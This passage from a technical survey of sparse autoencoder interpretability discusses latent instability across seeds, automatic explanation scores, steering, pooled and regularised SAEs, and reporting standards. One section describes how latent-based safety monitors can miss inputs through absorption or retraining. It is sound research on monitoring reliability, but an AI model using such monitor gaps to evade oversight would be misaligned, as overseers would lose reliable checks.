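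The claim that features are unique is about the model, so comparing SAE runs can't settle it alone. Suppose the model's next layer reads two directions in a plane separately, but the SAE's loss is the same for every rotation of them. Two runs will then disagree even though the model has definite features. Now suppose the model treats every direction in a plane alike, as it might for a circle of hues, but a few hues are much more common in the text, so the sparsity penalty favours latents that point at them. Two runs could then agree perfectly on directions that the model treats no differently from the others.

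Deciding between these cases requires interventions, such as steering along the recovered directions and along rotations of them within the same span. If each recovered direction changes one behaviour and each rotated direction changes several, that is evidence that the model uses the recovered directions.

Low basis agreement alone can't favour any of the three claims, because all three make it likely. If a latent would go unmatched nine times in ten under every explanation, finding it unmatched doesn't change their relative odds. The same is true of another possibility, that the latent is an accident of one run and represents nothing.

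### What researchers conclude from instability

Paulo and Belrose were testing the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model. Such a list might make it possible to verify that the model will never lie. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and that researchers should look for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which they can then subdivide. Low agreement between runs justifies giving up on any single dictionary as the complete list. But Paulo and Belrose attribute the low agreement to local optima in the training loss, which leaves open whether a unique list exists that training fails to find.

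Song and colleagues think that researchers should demand consistency because so much of their work already depends on it. Researchers who have explained thousands of latents can reuse those explanations after retraining only if the latents recur. When a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary and the explanations, outsiders can't check the latents against the data, so recurrence is one of the few signs that a latent isn't an accident. Steering and unlearning also depend on a well-defined target. Song and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for finding the model's true units, which is weaker than claiming that consistent latents are those units.

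High agreement between seeds is compatible with SAE latents that aren't canonical units of analysis. A canonical set, as Song and colleagues define it, would be unique, complete and atomic. Agreement between seeds tests uniqueness at one dictionary size, but not whether the set is complete or its members atomic. Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that latents are not canonical, though theirs is one of the earlier studies in which more than 90 per cent of GPT-2 latents recurred between seeds. Their argument depends little on seeds. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it rests on how latents change with dictionary size and can merge across dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose add that a "meta SAE" can break latents down into more specific ones.

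Bhalla and colleagues think the units should be geometric objects, such as the circle of weekdays, and a dictionary can tile the same object in several equally valid ways. On this view, a model could have a unique set of shapes without having a unique set of directions. Finding the shapes is difficult in practice. They consider grouping latents after training unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one concept, but they know of no better option at present.

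These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different latents. About half of the latents in the main GPT-2 setting reappear in nearly every run, and Song and colleagues' standard is already achievable for those. For the rest, Paulo and Belrose's description is the safest. Bhalla and colleagues' account would explain many of the unstable latents, but no published comparison has yet found matched groups with low basis agreement, high overlap beyond an activation-based baseline, and the same effect on the model.

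### Naming a latent

Researchers usually name a latent by having a language model explain it and then testing the explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues gave the model 15 passages in which a latent fired. The model then used its explanation to predict whether the latent fired in each of 14 other passages. The detection score is the share of correct predictions.

Latents from the GPT-2 with random weights could also get high detection scores, although few of them were stable at any matching threshold in a wide range. Even random weights turn different tokens into different activation vectors, so a latent can fire reliably on one word, and an explanation that names the word will be correct. But that explanation describes the input text, not anything the model has learned.

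The test may also be too easy. According to the paper, 12 of the 14 test passages came from the latent's strongest activations or from importance sampling. If the latent fired in all 12, a model that always predicted firing would score 0.86.

An explanation's content is more informative than its score about whether a latent is stable. Among explanations that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of those for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified 88 per cent of latents correctly from the explanation alone, on a test set with equal numbers of each kind. In the whole dictionary, however, stable latents outnumber unstable ones by about five to one. If GPT-5's error rate were the same for both kinds, about 42 per cent of the latents it flagged as unstable would be stable.

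Before building an argument on a named latent, it is worth training a few more SAEs to check whether the latent recurs. If it doesn't, the name may still accurately describe when the latent fires in the original SAE.

### Steering, counting and monitoring

Whether a latent recurs across runs matters less for steering, because one can directly test what adding its vector does. A latent that reliably produces the wanted change is useful even if no other run contains it. But it may represent only part of a concept, and Bhalla and colleagues point out that pushing along a single latent can move an activation off the manifold instead of along it.

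For example, suppose the days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and each has its own latent. To turn Monday into Wednesday, someone adds the Wednesday latent's decoder vector at strength 1. The result points exactly at Tuesday and lies 1.25 from the centre. At strength 5, it points within 12 degrees of Wednesday but is nearly five times too far from the centre. Landing on Wednesday also requires removing Monday's vector, so one has to know which latents form the group.

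Counting a model's features is harder still. Paulo and Belrose's nine runs produced roughly 103,000 latents that only one run found, more than three times the size of any single dictionary. If each run missed some features, the total number of distinct latents gives some indication of how many remain to be found. But if the runs chose different directions in shared subspaces, the total is meaningless, because a plane contains infinitely many directions and each new run can add more. It would then be better to count the dimensions the groups span.

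Relying on one latent for monitoring is risky even within a single run, because the latent may not activate on every input it seems to cover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, describes one such failure, called absorption. A latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a latent specific to "short" has taken over part of its direction. Another run may divide the same words differently, so retraining the SAE can change which inputs the monitor misses, even if the monitor's average accuracy stays the same.

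One can look for such gaps by training a linear probe (a simple classifier) for the same concept and checking the tokens where the probe responds but the latent doesn't. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable than SAE latents when the concept is known in advance. If an SAE spreads the concept over several latents, the monitor should use all of them.

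### Combining runs

One way to deal with unstable latents is to train many SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of several SAEs and removed near-duplicates. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and tuned it on about 2 million tokens. The more runs they pooled, the fewer unstable latents the new SAE had, and a modest number of runs was enough for stable latents to outnumber unstable ones. After tuning, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

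The table gives its scores on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disrupting one concept while sparing others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Gerasimov and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, so the small differences between them mean little. The pooled SAE is about as useful as an ordinary one, but it takes several training runs to make. They also caution that the result applies only to this construction, so it doesn't show that a single training run could be as stable without worse reconstruction.

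Selecting the most frequent latents is the wrong choice if the concern is missed features, because it discards latents that only one run found. If the unstable latents are instead alternative directions in a shared subspace, each has a low reappearance probability, so the selection can drop all of them and leave the subspace poorly covered. Tuning would then have to restore some of them, which may be why some latents in the pooled SAE moved towards lower reappearance probabilities during tuning. Gerasimov and colleagues take this shift as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

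Ensembling keeps the latents of every run. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a proposal by Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) to combine independently initialized SAEs by bagging or boosting. Bagging puts the runs side by side, which helps if each run missed something that another found. If the runs cover the same subspaces, bagging only adds more directions within them. Boosting usually means fitting each new model to the errors of the earlier ones. Relearning a subspace that the first SAE reconstructs well would do little to reduce a new SAE's loss, so the new SAE's latents are better candidates for missed features.

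### Changing the training

Other remedies are meant to make each run more repeatable. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalized the squared size of the weights in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that recurred by Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent.

With 40 active latents per token, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the rise in percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they didn't train one to check. Removing 90 per cent of the latents could help if the problem is redundant descriptions of the same subspaces, but it is likely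 to make the problem worse if the concern is missed features.

Steering also improved. The share of steered texts that a judge model counted as successes rose from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent. This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 regularised latents, for which Jedryszek and Crook got no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would lower the 13.0 per cent to 8.0.

Wang and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order. During training, only the latents before a random cut-off can contribute to the reconstruction, so the early ones have to be the most useful. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the early latents agreed better across seeds than in Matryoshka SAEs, which order latents only in a few large groups, but the average agreement over all latents was lower. Ordering can determine which directions a run uses for an important subspace, but later latents get less training, so ordering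 does little to help a run learn rare features it might miss.

The identifiable SAEs of Nelson and colleagues push latents that fire together to be nearly perpendicular. They also allow negative activations, so one latent can represent both directions along a line, for which an ordinary SAE often uses two. This leaves more latents for features that the run would otherwise miss. Nelson and colleagues report lower reconstruction error and better stability than for ordinary TopK SAEs. Favoring perpendicular latents also narrows the choice of directions within a shared subspace, but this helps only if the model's own features are nearly perpendicular when they occur together.

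Aligned training, from Brzozowski and Chung, constrains how each latent's encoder vector $w_i$ relates to its decoder vector:

$$w_i \cdot d_i = 1.$$

Moving the input one unit along $d_i$ then raises the latent's score by exactly one. In ordinary SAEs many latents have a product near zero, and Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that these are artefacts of training. The constraint nearly eliminated dead latents, raised the average similarity between runs, and improved reconstruction in most settings. It still lets the decoder point in any direction, so it doesn't obviously favour one candidate direction over another. Some of the gain in similarity may come from having fewer dead latents, and comparing only live latents would show how much.

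### Agreement that a rule produces

If several sets of directions reconstruct the activations equally well, a rule that favours one of them will make all runs learn the same set, whether or not the model uses it. For example, the loss of a linear autoencoder determines only a subspace. With ordered latents and perpendicular decoder vectors, the only solution, up to sign, is the principal components of the data in order of decreasing variance.

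Suppose a model has two features, along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Each appears alone on half the tokens, with a strength of 1 or −1 equally often. The principal components are (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89). Every run that finds the best solution returns these two directions, and neither is a feature of the model.

Runs can also agree on wrong directions without any ordering rule. In a synthetic test with 100 known directions, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true directions. Ordered SAEs scored higher, at 0.66 with each other and 0.81 with the true directions. Training can also produce agreement directly. Mutual Feature Regularization (Marks and colleagues, 2024) trains SAEs side by side and rewards them for being similar, so their agreement is no evidence about independent runs.

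The best reply is that sparsity is a rule of this kind too. Without it, training an autoencoder would not favor any particular directions, so anyone who trusts SAEs already accepts that the right rule can reveal how a model represents things. Wang and colleagues prove such a result for their ordered SAEs. If the data are sparse, non-negative sums of directions that satisfy the spark condition, and some directions occur more often than others, the best solution consists of exactly the directions that make up the data. By this reasoning, a rule that raises agreement without harming reconstruction might produce SAEs that describe the model better.

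Agreement among runs that follow the same rule for choosing directions can't show that the rule is right, though it may be, and other evidence can show it. If ordered, aligned and weight-regularised SAEs all arrived at the same directions within a subspace, it would be hard to attribute the choice to any one rule. Barez and colleagues recommend trying several types of SAE for this reason. Better steering is also relevant evidence, although in Jedryszek and Crook's experiment it could come from having fewer latents.

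Another approach is to change the model to fit the constraint on the SAE. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with an SAE whose decoder vectors must be perpendicular. Training builds these directions into the model, so they are features of the fine-tuned model but may not be features of the original.

Even an arbitrary choice of directions can be useful. The choice of Greenwich for zero longitude was arbitrary, but maps are easier to compare because everyone uses it. Repeatable latents would likewise let researchers reuse explanations and check each other's work, which is much of what Song and colleagues ask for.

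### What to report

Barez and colleagues recommend that SAE studies report the share of dead latents, the share of duplicates and the stability across seeds. A paper that claims basis ambiguity should also give:

- what the seed controlled, and how well the runs agreed before the first training step;
- the full distribution of matched cosines for live latents, along with any threshold and whether the encoder counted;
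- the rule for choosing groups, fixed before measuring overlap, and the size of each group;
- overlap in both directions, with the scores for random subspaces, activation-based subspaces and mismatched groups;
- the overlap of matched stable latents under the same procedure;
- the effects of removing single latents and whole groups in both runs, on the same inputs;
- whether the result holds under at least one other sparsity rule;
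- whether the claim is about what training finds, what the objective prefers or what the model uses.
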